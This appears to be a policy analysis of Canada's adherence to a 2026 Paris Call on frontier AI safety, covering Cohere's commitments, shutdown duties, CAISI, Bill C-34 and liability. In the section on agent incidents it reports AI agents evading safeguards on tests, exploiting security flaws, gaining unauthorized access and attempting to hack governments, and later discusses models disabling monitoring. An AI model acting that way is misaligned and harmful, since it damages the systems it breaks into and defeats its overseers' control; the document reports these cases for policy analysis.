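- **Governments and regional organisations** should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
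- **UN member states** should build on existing arrangements and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross agreed thresholds of capability.

The Paris Call is weaker than the text leaders signed in September. Its promise on outside evaluation is heavily qualified, and it sets no thresholds and creates no new institution. Much of the softening is probably because the companies had to agree to the wording in Paris. The leaders who signed in September were mostly making demands of companies that had not signed, and it is easy to demand that someone else accept mandatory testing. The weaker wording therefore does not show that Ottawa became less committed between September and November.

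Carney had already endorsed firmer demands when Canada signed the September call, so refusing a milder text on the same subject would have been awkward. Ottawa's list for the Paris Call has six states. Five of them, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway, had signed in September, and the sixth is France, the host. Even so, 15 of the 20 countries that signed in September, including Germany, Spain and Australia, are on neither published list for November. France may not have asked all of them, but their absence means that signing in September did not automatically lead to signing in Paris.

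### Incidents with AI agents

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. The September text refers to recent cases in which AI systems had got around the safeguards on tests, exploited security flaws and gained "unauthorized access to real-world systems", and it bases demands on them. Prime Minister Carney's signature on that text is the clearest evidence that such incidents influenced the Canadian government.

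Canadian reporters made the same connection. As background to the signing, Scott reports that rogue agents had tried to hack businesses and governments, sometimes successfully. Scott's article links to two earlier BetaKit articles, one on 1,200 OpenAI agents that went rogue and the other on an AI's attempt to hack Canada. Scott does not say which attempts succeeded, or claim that the one against Canada led the government to sign. In Vancouver, Solomon called cybersecurity threats "very real" and mentioned the federal cybersecurity centre's work, but he did not refer to the attempt to hack Canada in the remarks that Jäger quotes.

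It would still have given Ottawa a practical reason to want the Paris Call's third commitment, on early warnings. American companies make most frontier models. If an agent running on one of these models attacks a Canadian government system, the developer may hold the records that show what happened and whether the same fault could recur. Canadian officials need the developer's cooperation to get those records quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in Paris. They promised very little about reporting incidents, but Ottawa had few other agreements that included the companies.

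The incidents also help explain why Canada signed when it did. Bengio had warned of dangers to humanity for years while Canadian policy concentrated on growth. In 2026, officials could see some of what he had warned about in the systems' behaviour. However, Amodei, Altman and Musk made their public appeals in the same few weeks, and no statement by Carney or Solomon shows whether the incidents or the appeals influenced them more.

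### Closer ties with France and Europe

Carney's government has a stated policy of building partnerships in Europe. The Prime Minister's statement on the June visit to Paris opens by describing a "more dangerous and divided world" in which Canada is "diversifying our partnerships abroad". Carney said that he and Macron were collaborating on AI, defence and security, and online safety. They announced an agreement that will make it easier to exchange classified information, including on AI and cybersecurity. Canada and France also have a trade relationship to protect, with $15.2 billion in goods traded in 2025.

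Canada and France were cooperating on AI before Carney took office. In September 2024, his predecessor, Justin Trudeau, and Macron issued a joint call for a responsible approach to AI (Government of Canada, 2024). They promised to coordinate more closely as Canada prepared to chair the G7 and France prepared to host the AI Action Summit. Canada also works with the European Union through a digital partnership. According to the Government of Canada's *Joint Statement of the first meeting of the Canada-European Union Digital Partnership* (2025), Solomon co-chaired that meeting in Montréal in December 2025 with Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology.

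Von der Leyen then made AI safety part of the relationship. Speaking in France on 16 September 2026, with Carney in the audience, she said Europe would work with "like-minded partners like Canada, the United Kingdom and others" and named model evaluation, verification and early warning among the tasks. Evaluation and early warning became two of the main subjects of the Paris Call. When Macron invited signatures in November, he was asking Canada for roughly the same cooperation with France that von der Leyen had proposed with Europe.

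Signing also risked straining relations with the United States. On 22 September US President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. Carney had already signed the Call for Control by then, and he later signed in Paris without the United States. He may have expected little objection from the US government, since its treasury secretary took part in the Paris discussion and the text placed no duty on any American company that had not signed. Or he may have thought signing was worth the offence it would cause. His public remarks do not make clear which he believed.

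The evidence for the diplomatic motive is therefore circumstantial but substantial, and the motive explains some things that concern about frontier models does not. A government worried only about AI agents could have put its effort into the technology stability board or its existing partnership with Britain. Macron's text let Canada make a public commitment alongside France, with which Carney was building closer ties in defence, trade and intelligence. The two motives are compatible, because a country that cannot set rules for American developers on its own needs partners to influence them.

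### Does wider adoption conflict with safety?

The trust argument is strongest when a bad product hurts the buyer. A hospital harms its own patients if its AI system invents a diagnosis, so it has a strong reason to prefer a system that outsiders have tested. Sales to hospitals are therefore likely to rise as such tests become more common.

Many of the risks in the Paris Call fall on people who are not the developer's customers. An accounting firm that uses a model to draft letters loses nothing directly if the same model helps a stranger attack a power grid in another country. The firm may rightly trust the model for letters, and its purchases do not reward the developer for reducing the danger to others. A government that wants frontier models tested for such risks has to insist on it for the sake of people who are not customers, even when testing delays a product that Canadian firms want.

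Openness can also reduce trust. If a developer reports that one of its agents broke into an outside company's network during a test, the report helps other developers and the authorities. But it also gives small businesses a reason, perhaps a good one, to hesitate before adopting AI. Ministers who have been encouraging those businesses to adopt it may then be tempted to keep the incident quiet. This conflict between openness and trust is strongest over incident reporting, where the signatories of the Paris Call promised least.

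Solomon's answer in Vancouver offered one way to reconcile the two aims. He distinguished between AI that is already tested and regulated, which Canadians can keep adopting, and frontier AI, on which governments must cooperate. But the same models are often both at the frontier and in everyday use. A general-purpose frontier model can be available in office software within weeks, and a firm can adopt it for routine work without the kind of approval a medical device needs.

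He also described Bengio's project as a longer-term answer, saying, "To solve the alignment problem, you've got to build better AI." Bengio believes LawZero can build a capable system that cannot go rogue. If it does, Canadians could adopt that system widely with much less danger. But Scientist AI is still a research programme, and Canadian firms and government departments are choosing among existing models now.

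Adoption can also depend on frontier safety even when individual buyers ignore it, because a disaster caused by one company's model could turn the public against every company's models, as well as harming people directly. This gives a government that cares mainly about growth a reason to support testing and early warnings. It is a weaker reason than concern for the victims, since a disaster is uncertain and the benefits of faster adoption are immediate.

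For now, Canada can pursue both aims without giving up much. The Paris Call places no obligations on the firms and departments that use AI, and its signatories did not promise to slow anything down. But if an evaluator found a serious danger in a model that many Canadian businesses already relied on, Ottawa would have to choose between telling them to stop using it and letting them continue while the developer looked for a remedy. When the reporter in Vancouver asked whether Canada should slow its adoption of AI, Solomon talked about safeguards, and in the remarks Jäger quotes, he did not answer yes or no.

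## What did Cohere take on by signing?

Cohere accepted the promises that all signatories of the Paris Call made together, including compliance with recognised safety standards. If it counts as a developer of frontier models, it also promised to disclose what its models can do, support outside testing and have a way to shut a model down. These duties best suit a company that runs its models on computers it controls. Cohere often installs its models on customers' computers and lets anyone download some of them, so the shutdown duty covers only part of its business.

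### The company and its customers

Cohere, founded in Toronto in 2019, sells mainly to businesses and governments. Its general-purpose language models are called Command. Its website also lists models that transcribe speech, translate, read documents and rank search results, along with North, a platform for using AI at work. The federal government announced a partnership with Cohere in August 2025. The announcement, *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (2025), lists Oracle, Dell, RBC, Bell, Fujitsu, LG CNS and SAP among the firms Cohere works with. Chief executive Aidan Gomez says Cohere's systems also run inside defence ministries.

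Cohere's main selling point is what it calls "sovereign AI", which lets a customer keep its data, and the model that processes them, away from foreign suppliers. Gomez promoted the idea to the G7 leaders on 17 June 2026, the day of their working lunch in Evian. The headline of his Fortune article, *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders' choice* (Gomez, 2026), described their choice as "sovereign AI or digital serfdom". At about the same time, the US government temporarily cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's latest models, which gave him a good example of the risk of relying on foreign suppliers.

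Cohere is large for a Canadian AI company but much smaller than the leading American ones. Riehl (2026), in *Aidan Gomez says Cohere won't get into the business of making chips*, reported that a merger with the German developer Aleph Alpha would bring Cohere's staff to more than 1,000. AI minister Evan Solomon said the merger would create the largest AI company outside the United States and China. Press reports in September put Cohere's likely value at US$20 billion. Anthropic's last valuation was US$965 billion, nearly fifty times as much.

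### Is Cohere a frontier developer?

The signatories did not define "frontier model", so Cohere has to decide whether the developers' duties apply to it. Among its products, only the Command models could plausibly qualify. Systems that transcribe speech or rank search results are not general-purpose, however well they perform.

McLauchlan (2026), in *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*, calls Cohere "Canada's only frontier LLM developer" (LLM stands for large language model). The description may mean only that no other Canadian company trains LLMs on a similar scale. It doesn't show that Command A+, which McLauchlan describes as Cohere's most powerful model so far, can match the best models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

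There are signs that it can't. In the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026), the government said its money would let the company develop "far more advanced models and products". A government probably wouldn't say that about a company whose models were already among the most advanced. The gap in valuation also suggests that Cohere has much less to spend on training, though valuations reflect sales and investors' hopes as well as the quality of models.

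Cohere probably doesn't have a frontier model, if the term means one of the most capable models in the world at a given time. But the company has accepted the label before, so it could not easily argue now that rules for frontier developers don't apply to it. It was one of the sixteen companies that first signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024, and in February 2025 it published a Secure AI Frontier Model Framework, its policy for managing risks from its models.

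Cohere would also gain little credit from a signature that excluded those duties. It would still have promised to help build the common framework for testing, publish non-sensitive findings and comply with recognised standards, but it would not be bound by three of the five firmest promises in the text. The sensible reading is that Cohere signed as a frontier developer, and that the qualifier "proportionate to the risk" allows for lighter outside testing if its models prove less dangerous than those of the leading developers.

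### Disclosure and outside testing

A developer has to disclose its models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. For Cohere, an obvious capability to cover is hacking. Gomez wrote in September that the capabilities used to find weaknesses in a customer's code can also be used to find them in someone else's, and in October the company bought Aisle, a Czech start-up that uses AI for cybersecurity. If Cohere builds Aisle's expertise into its models, customers and governments will want to know how much the models could help attackers as well as defenders.

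A published report may not be enough for the customers who bear the most risk. A bank that connects a model to its internal systems needs to know how that setup can fail, including which files the model can read and which actions it can take without approval. Cohere may tell the bank this privately. The disclosure clause does not specify an audience, so private warnings to customers might satisfy it, but they would not help outside researchers.

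Command A+ is an open-weight model, so anyone with enough computing power can download and test it. An institute such as CAISI can do so without an invitation and publish what it finds without Cohere's permission. This makes Cohere more open to outside testing than a company that keeps its models on its own servers.

The evaluation duty therefore matters most before release, when only Cohere has the model. Early testing is more valuable for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because Cohere cannot take back weights it has released. But the Paris Call does not require access before release, so Cohere could wait until the model is out and invite evaluators to download it.

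### Models on a customer's own servers

Cohere offers what it calls private deployments, in which the customer runs the model on its own premises or in an isolated part of a cloud provider's network. Cohere is usually not the organisation that can switch off a model deployed this way, and the developers promised shutdown mechanisms only for operations "within their control".

| Where the model runs | Who can stop it | Does the shutdown promise apply? |
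|---|---|---|
| Cohere's own training runs and internal use | Cohere | Yes, explicitly |
| A service that Cohere operates for customers | Cohere | Yes |
| A customer's servers or private cloud | The customer, and Cohere only if it has kept some access | Probably not |
| Downloaded copies of open-weight models | Whoever holds the copy | No |

Suppose a bank in Frankfurt runs a Command model in its own data centre to answer payment queries and update customers' records, and the model starts changing records without being asked. The bank's engineers can stop the program and revoke its passwords, but Cohere's engineers in Toronto may have no connection to the machine and may not hear about the problem for days.

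A remote off switch would defeat the purpose of the product, though it looks like the obvious remedy. The bank chose private deployment partly so that no foreign company or government could cut it off, as happened to Anthropic's foreign users in June. If Cohere kept a switch, a court or government might order the company to use it, and a hacker who broke into Cohere might use it too. For a defence ministry, that danger could easily outweigh the benefit of having the switch.

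The better solution is probably a shutdown switch that the customer controls. Cohere could design its software so that one command stops the model, ends any tasks it has started and removes its access to other systems. Its contracts could require customers to test that command and to report serious incidents. On a strict reading of the Paris Call, Cohere might already owe its customers this switch, since it controls the design of the software even where it doesn't control the machine. I don't expect that reading to prevail, because the qualifier most naturally describes the operations to be shut down.

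Private deployment also makes it harder to give early warnings. A developer that runs its own service can check its records for signs of trouble, but one whose model runs in a sealed network has to rely on what the customer reports. Cohere's customers did not sign the Paris Call. Banks have reputations to protect and defence ministries have secrets, so neither is likely to volunteer much, which limits what Cohere can share.

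### Open-weight models

Cohere has publicly promised to keep releasing models that anyone can download. In July 2026 it signed an open letter by Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, supporting open-weight AI. The letter had more than fifty signatories by then, and McLauchlan reports that Cohere was the only one headquartered in Canada. Co-founder Nick Frosst explained Cohere's position on X, writing that people who use the technology should control it and that otherwise it would be "just another piece of tech oligarchy control". He added of Cohere's own releases, "We will keep doing that."

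By signing in Paris four months later, Cohere acknowledged the risk that others will remove a model's safeguards. The two positions are compatible if the model would not be very dangerous even without its safeguards. But the federal money is meant to produce much stronger models, and at some level of ability the same policy could give attackers serious help.

Cohere could prepare for that by removing the safeguards itself before each release and testing the model without them. A test of the model as released measures how well it refuses dangerous requests, but evaluators may learn little from it about what the model can do once someone has removed the refusals. The Paris Call includes no request for a test without safeguards, but such a test would be the natural way for Cohere to act on the risk it acknowledged and to find out whether Frosst's promise needs an exception.

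### What the Paris Call adds to Cohere's earlier promises

Much of the Paris Call repeats what Cohere had already agreed to. In September 2023 Cohere joined the Canadian government's voluntary code of conduct for advanced generative AI, which covers testing and publishing a system's capabilities and limitations. The Seoul commitments of 2024 also cover public reporting and outside testing, and are more demanding than the Paris Call because they include risk thresholds at which a company must stop.

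The clearest addition for Cohere is the duty to have a way to shut a model down during training and internal use. The earlier promises covered risk in general terms and did not mention this. It is also the part of the shutdown duty that fits Cohere best, since the company controls its own training runs whatever happens to the finished model. Compliance should not be expensive, and an evaluator could check it by asking Cohere to demonstrate the shutdown mechanism.

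A second addition is the promise to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and a shared repository. A company that decides how to report its own results can choose tests on which it does well. If results were published in a common format, a hospital in Winnipeg could compare Command with Mistral's or OpenAI's models on the same test. Such comparisons might embarrass a smaller developer whose models scored badly on ability, but they might also favour one whose models proved harder to misuse.

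The promise of strict compliance with safety standards could become the most demanding addition of all, once Ottawa or another government recognises some.

### Gomez on who should write the rules

Scott's BetaKit article about the signing quotes nobody from Cohere, so the best guide to Cohere's thinking is what Gomez said in September, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower development. Amodei had asked the US government to relax its antitrust rules so that AI companies could cooperate on safety. Gomez told an investment summit in Toronto on 15 September that such a request from any chief executive should be a warning sign, according to L'Écho de Laval's *Les entreprises ne devraient pas s'autoréguler sur la sécurité en IA* (2026). He accepted that the risks were real. According to The Canadian Press' *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (2026),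 he objected to leaving a "small group of companies in Silicon Valley" in charge of safety.

He had made the case at length two days earlier in *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* (2026), an essay on Cohere's website. He wrote that "AI needs guardrails" and that the dispute was over who writes them and whose interests they protect. He described the arrangement that the large laboratories wanted as a cartel.

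The essay relies on two historical examples. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission needed reliable bond ratings for its rules on capital. By Gomez's account, it approved three rating firms and never published criteria by which others could qualify. The firms were paid by the companies whose bonds they rated. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, and they later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities that helped bring on the financial crisis. In the second example, car makers in Europe won an exemption from competition law in 1985 after arguing that modern vehicles were too complex and dangerous for just anyone to sell and service.

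The rating agencies are the better comparison because they show how outside evaluation can fail when evaluators depend on the companies they judge and new evaluators cannot compete. That is a reason to publish the criteria and change how evaluators are paid. It doesn't show that evaluation is useless, and Gomez's subtitle asks for "evidenced standards". He also has an obvious commercial interest, since expensive rules written by Anthropic and OpenAI would burden a company of Cohere's size more, but that doesn't make him wrong about the danger.

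The Paris Call addresses part of his objection. Governments helped to make it, national authorities are to set or recognise the standards, and six of the ten companies on Ottawa's list have their headquarters outside the United States. But the signatories did not decide who qualifies as an independent evaluator or who pays. The largest laboratories have the most staff to work out the details of a common framework, so they may still have the most influence over it. Cohere can oppose that more effectively as a signatory than from outside, which would be a good reason to sign, though Gomez may have had others.

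His view of the risks matches the text less closely. At a conference in Montréal on 16 September, he called estimates of the chance of human extinction, such as 10 per cent, "extremely misleading" and compared them to a "gut vibe check", according to Be Giant's *How leaders of Canadian-made AI are working to dampen fears*. He was more worried about cyberattacks and help with bioweapons, which he described as "real, tangible, measurable things".

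Cohere then signed a declaration that names loss of control as well as misuse. A person can consistently reject invented percentages and want a reliable way to stop a model. But skepticism about those percentages may affect which tests the company runs. If Cohere tests carefully for help with cyberattacks and hardly at all for attempts to evade supervision, it will know of few loss-of-control risks to disclose. Gomez's own standard of measurable risk is a reason to run both kinds of test, since evaluators can measure whether a model tries to disable its monitoring without estimating the chance of human extinction.

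### Ottawa as shareholder and overseer

On 29 October 2026, eleven days before the Paris Call, Prime Minister Mark Carney announced that the federal government would invest up to $1.6 billion in Cohere in exchange for shares. That is about US$1.14 billion (Chang, 2026, *Canada invests CAD1.6 billion in Cohere to build AI independence*). At the valuation reported in September, the full sum would buy roughly 6 per cent of the company. The final share may differ, because Cohere says the funding round could reach $7 billion (Potter, 2026, *Ottawa's $1.6 billion stake in Cohere comes with a promise*).

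The government will pay in stages, and Cohere must report regularly on its progress. In return, the company agreed to:

- create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada by 2030;
- put $1.7 billion or more into extra computing capacity in the country by the same year;
- keep its incorporation and headquarters in Canada;
- invest in Canadian research partnerships and create opportunities for students and recent graduates;
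- keep working with CAISI "to champion the safe development and use of advanced AI".

The company soon pledged more than the minimum on jobs. MobileSyrup published *Cohere pledges to invest $4 billion into R&D, create 1,500 jobs* (2026) four days later.

Unlike the economic terms, the safety term has no numbers or dates. "Keep working" suggests that Cohere and CAISI already cooperate, but to "champion" safe development could mean anything from testing unreleased models to speaking at conferences. The announcement gives jobs and investment in Canada as examples of what Cohere must report on. Cohere could also have to report on safety, though the government did not say so.

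Ottawa had already funded Cohere in March 2025, when it completed an investment of up to $240 million in a $725 million computing project for the company. The Logic reported that some Canadian data centre operators objected because Cohere had chosen CoreWeave, an American competitor, to provide the facility. A senior official replied that the choice was Cohere's and that no other Canadian AI firm was large enough to justify such new infrastructure. That leaves Ottawa dependent on Cohere, with no Canadian developer of similar size to turn to if it fails.

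Ottawa is therefore a partner and prospective shareholder of a company that it may have to supervise. Under the Paris Call, national authorities establish or recognise the safety standards and oversee compliance with them. If a federal evaluator found that a new Command model gave attackers dangerous help and its release was delayed, Cohere could lose customers and the government's own shares could lose value. An official who had to recommend that delay would also know that Prime Minister Carney had said at the announcement, "It is in all our interests for Cohere to succeed."

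In McLauchlan's *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere* (2026), Carney defends Ottawa's investment as being made on a "commercial basis", alongside Nvidia, Bell and Germany's Schwarz Group. This responds to people who suspect a subsidy, but it does not remove the conflict of interest. It arguably makes the conflict worse, because a commercial investor expects the shares to gain value.

There are better answers. A stake of about 6 per cent is small relative to the federal budget, and a serious accident would hurt the share price far more than a delayed release. Investors can also obtain information that regulators struggle to get. Because Ottawa is paying in stages, it has unusual leverage over this one developer. It could make the next instalment conditional on giving evaluators access before release, which is more than the Paris Call requires of Cohere. Canada has also supervised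 its own property before. The federal government bought the Trans Mountain oil pipeline in 2018, and a separate federal regulator continued to oversee it.

That precedent depends on the pipeline regulator's independence. It had legal powers and did not report to the people managing the investment. Until a Canadian body has a similar position over AI, I think the objection is strong, though it supports keeping the two jobs apart and does not show that the investment was a mistake. In the meantime, Ottawa could ask Britain's AI Security Institute, which already works with CAISI, to test Cohere's next model and publish its conclusions. Britain has no reported stake in the company. Gomez would find it hard to refuse, because he objects to evaluators who make their living from the companies they grade.

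## Which Canadian laws and institutions could carry out the commitments?

Five promises in the Paris Call fall at least partly to governments: evaluating models, recognising safety standards, clarifying liability, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. Canada has a law or public body relevant to each, but Parliament wrote none of these laws with frontier models in mind, and no federal official can order a developer to hand over a model for testing. Bill C-34, the online safety bill before the House of Commons, would create a regulator with real powers over the companies that run AI chatbots. However, the bill mainly addresses harm to chatbot users and would do little about an AI agent that breaks into someone's computers.

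No bill on frontier AI appears to have followed the signing by 5 December 2026.

### The AI law that lapsed

The federal government has tried once to pass a general AI statute. In June 2022 it introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of Bill C-27, which would also have replaced the federal privacy law for businesses. The act covered "high-impact" AI systems and left the definition to later regulations. A company responsible for such a system would have had to assess and reduce its risks, and to notify the minister as soon as feasible if the system's use caused, or was likely to cause, material harm. The minister could have ordered an audit of a company that seemed to be breaking the rules, or ordered a company to stop using a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. Late in 2023 the government proposed extra duties for general-purpose systems, which include large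 language models.

Bill C-27 died in committee on 6 January 2025, when Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign as prime minister and the Governor General prorogued Parliament at his request. Prorogation ends a session, along with any government bills that have not passed. Mark Carney's government, which at first concentrated on growth, has not brought the act back. Critics had objected that the bill left too much to regulations and gave oversight to the department that promotes the AI industry.

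Even if the bill had passed in early 2025, Canada might have no working rules today, because the government expected to spend about two years on regulations after passage. But the bill included an audit power and a duty to report harm, the two things Ottawa most lacks for keeping its Paris Call promises.

### What Bill C-34 would do

Marc Miller, the minister of Canadian identity and culture, introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. In its announcement, the Government of Canada (2026) acknowledged that existing laws respond to harm after it happens and require online services to do very little to prevent it. Its public summary, *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, adds that voluntary action by digital services has not kept pace with online harms. The same reasoning would support binding rules for frontier models, but the government has not drawn that conclusion.

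The bill would be among the first Canadian statutes to place safety duties directly on chatbot operators, according to *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026), a summary by the law firm Osler. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), as introduced, defines a chatbot service as an AI system that the public in Canada can reach through a website or application, that converses in natural language, and that can simulate a sustained human-like relationship. The general chatbots from OpenAI and Anthropic fit this definition. The duties apply only to services with more users than a threshold Cabinet will set, and to smaller services that Cabinet designates because they pose a significant risk of harm to individuals in Canada.

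An operator's "duty to act responsibly" has several parts:

- **Harmful content:** the operator must take adequate measures against the chatbot giving users any of seven kinds of content, including terrorist material and content that incites violence.
- **Crisis protocol:** if a user expresses suicidal thoughts, or an intention to self-harm or to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation. It must then direct the user to a crisis service where a human being is available at that moment.
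- **Harmful behaviour:** the operator must reduce the risk that the chatbot poses as a human or a licensed professional, manipulates users into emotional attachment, or encourages self-harm or violence.
- **Complaints:** users must be able to flag problems and reach a contact person.

Each operator would also have to submit and publish a digital safety plan that sets out its own assessment of the risks, its measures against them and how well those measures work.

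A new Digital Safety Commission, with three to five full-time members appointed by Cabinet, would enforce these duties. It could summon witnesses, send inspectors and order an operator to change its practices, and the Federal Court could enforce its orders. A company that breached its duties would face a penalty of up to $10 million or 3 per cent of its gross global revenue, whichever was greater. The maximum for a company with revenue of $20 billion would be $600 million. Each day of a continuing breach would count as a separate violation. Disobeying an order or misleading an inspector would be an offence, with fines of up to $20 million or 5 per cent of revenue. A company that could prove it had exercised due diligence would face neither the penalties nor the fines.

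The bill is still some way from becoming law. The House debated it in October, and the heritage committee then approved at least 16 hours of hearings, starting in the week of 16 November, according to Geist's *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026). Miller appeared before the committee on 1 December (Geist, *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, 2026). As of 5 December, one day of public testimony remained, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), and the committee will turn to amendments in the new year. The government has a majority, so Miller can decide which amendments pass.

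After that, the bill needs a final vote in the House, passage through the Senate and royal assent, and Cabinet then chooses when each part takes effect. The regulations will take longer. Michael Geist (2026), a law professor at the University of Ottawa, objected in June that nearly every key component, including which AI systems the bill covers, depends on regulations that do not yet exist. One MP defended this in the October debate, claiming that a bill settling every issue would run to 1,500 pages, which Geist found implausible. The chatbot duties are unlikely to apply to anyone soon.

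### Would Bill C-34 cover frontier risks?

Bill C-34 does not require anyone to test a model for misuse or loss of control, the main concerns of the Paris Call, but it would cover some misuse indirectly. Its definition of terrorism content includes offering someone training, skills or expertise for a terrorist act. If a chatbot taught a user with a political cause to make a nerve agent, it would be communicating harmful content, and its operator would need adequate measures against that. Teaching an extortionist who wanted money would probably fall outside the definition, which requires a political, religious or ideological purpose. This gap may not matter much for weapons, since a company can rarely tell a user's motive and would have to block the instructions for everyone.

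The bill covers cyberattacks less well, because its definitions of terrorism and incitement depend on physical violence and damage to property. Instructions for wrecking a power station's equipment in support of a cause might qualify, but help with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, almost certainly would not.

Loss of control is further outside the bill, because every harmful behaviour the bill lists concerns how a chatbot treats its user. The Commission could add "any other type of behaviour" by regulation, and it could try to add breaking into computer systems, since one of the bill's purposes is to reduce harm to users "and other persons". An operator would argue that courts usually read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the items before it, and would have a fair chance of winning.

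Even on a generous reading, the bill covers only services on publicly accessible websites and applications. It would not cover models in training or models that only a developer's staff can use, and the shutdown promise in the Paris Call begins with those models. It would also not cover Cohere's private deployments, so the government's main AI bill would hardly regulate the only Canadian company that signed in Paris.

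The most useful provision for frontier safety may be the requirement that operators summarise research on harmful chatbot behaviour in their safety plans. It covers any research by the company, or on its behalf, into behaviour that poses a risk of significant physical or psychological harm, even if the bill doesn't list that behaviour. A developer whose tests showed that its public chatbot could help a user to poison a water supply might have to report the finding to the Commission, but a company that ran no such tests would have no results to summarise. The developer could leave trade secrets and confidential technical information out of the published version of its plan.

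MPs could improve on this in the new year. MediaPolicy.ca reports that Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, advised the committee to spell out in the bill that safety plans must address addictive design, recommender systems and other specific subjects. The committee could likewise require safety plans for chatbots to address cyber misuse and help with weapons. It probably could not add rules for models in training, because committee amendments must stay within the scope of the bill that the House approved in principle. The amendments that MediaPolicy.ca expects are on other subjects, namely hate speech and the ban on social media accounts for children under 16, and Miller has shown interest in adding gaming platforms such as Roblox.

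Two AI safety advocates gave the bill a qualified welcome in June. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, the founder of Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, called it "an important first step if the bill is well put together", in a Canadian Press story carried by CKOM. His caution was warranted, since the details are still missing six months later. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist in British Columbia, wanted Ottawa to go further on sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter users and agree with them, according to CP24's *AI safety advocates say bill a good first step on regulation* (2026). His concern is justified, because the bill restricts manipulation only where a chatbot encourages an emotional attachment that may lead a user to withdraw socially or lose touch with reality, and a chatbot that praised a user's disastrous investment plan would not breach that rule.

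Both men were judging the bill as a law about chatbots. As a way to carry out the Paris Call, it is much weaker.

### CAISI and outside evaluation

CAISI, the federal AI safety institute, is the body best suited to evaluating frontier models. The government launched it within the industry department in November 2024, with a budget of $50 million over five years. The further $50 million in this year's AI strategy would double that. CAISI funds academic research through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, and works with the National Research Council on projects that the government chooses. Ottawa therefore designed it largely as a research programme, rather than to test a company's newest model in the three weeks before its release.

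The government set up CAISI without an act of Parliament, so CAISI has no power to demand documents, enter premises or delay a model's release. If a model's weights are not public, CAISI can only ask the company for access, and the company breaks no Canadian law by refusing.

Bill C-34 might give CAISI indirect access to operators' systems. With a warrant, an inspector from the new Commission could enter an operator's premises, use the computers there to examine information and bring along anyone whose help the inspector needed, including a CAISI engineer. The Commission could also sign agreements with federal departments and agencies in support of the bill's purposes. But inspectors could use these powers only to check or ensure compliance with the bill, so a CAISI engineer could examine a chatbot's crisis protocol but could not test the model's ability to hack a bank.

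CAISI has a modest record as an evaluator. Its best-known testing is joint work with foreign institutes, including a 2025 exercise on AI agents that covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. That exercise was meant more to improve testing methods than to judge particular models. CAISI does not appear to have published evaluations of frontier models comparable to those from Britain's AI Security Institute. It is also unclear how many people CAISI has for this work. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) names CAISI but gives no headcount.

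That partnership may be the quickest way for Canada to get better at evaluation. The renewal of 13 October builds on a May 2024 agreement and provides for sending sensitive reports through channels within the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The two governments are also "exploring" staff exchanges, but they did not set a date for any exchange or joint evaluation. Sending a few CAISI engineers to London for a year would cost very little, and Canada would learn more from it than from most written standards. The partnership gives neither institute legal powers in the other's country.

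Canada also belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which the declaration names. It was a founding member in November 2024, when the group was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network organises joint exercises like the one on agents, and its members compare results. It can help CAISI test a model well once CAISI has it, but it has no authority to make a developer provide one.

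### Safety standards

Canada has no national authority that sets or recognises safety standards for frontier models. The closest body is the Standards Council of Canada, a federal Crown corporation that accredits the organisations that write Canadian standards and those that certify compliance. It also represents Canada in the international bodies that have produced AI standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how a company should manage its AI systems. These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory.

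Some regulators can already impose requirements within their own sectors. Health Canada decides whether an AI medical device may go on sale. The federal banking regulator has issued a guideline, effective May 2027, on how banks and insurers should manage the risks of the models they use, including AI models. To satisfy the regulator, a bank may well demand test results from Cohere or OpenAI. But such rules protect only the bank and its customers.

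The partnership with Britain includes work on interoperable standards, meaning standards similar enough for each country to accept compliance with the other's. Ottawa could, without new legislation, recognise a British testing protocol for frontier models and make compliance a condition of its AI purchases. That would not bind developers that sell nothing to the government, but it would give Canadian signatories a standard to follow, which they now lack.

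### Liability

The declaration's clause on liability is difficult for the federal government to carry out because most of the relevant law is provincial. Under the Constitution Act, 1867, the provinces legislate on property and civil rights, which include contracts, negligence and most claims for defective products. Parliament controls criminal law and some areas of business regulation.

Product liability rules also vary within Canada. In Ontario and the other common-law provinces, a person injured by a defective product generally has to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Under Quebec's Civil Code, a manufacturer must compensate people injured by a safety defect unless it proves a defence, such as that nobody could have known of the defect when it sold the product. If an AI model injured people in both Toronto and Montreal, the Montreal victims might have an easier case. Lawyers would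 also argue over whether a model is a product.

A Canadian court must first decide that it has jurisdiction over a foreign developer. It looks for a real connection with the province, such as business the company does there or harm it caused there. A victim who wins may then have to ask a California court to enforce the judgment.

Bill C-34 would not help victims to recover their losses. The penalties go to the federal treasury, and the bill provides no compensation.

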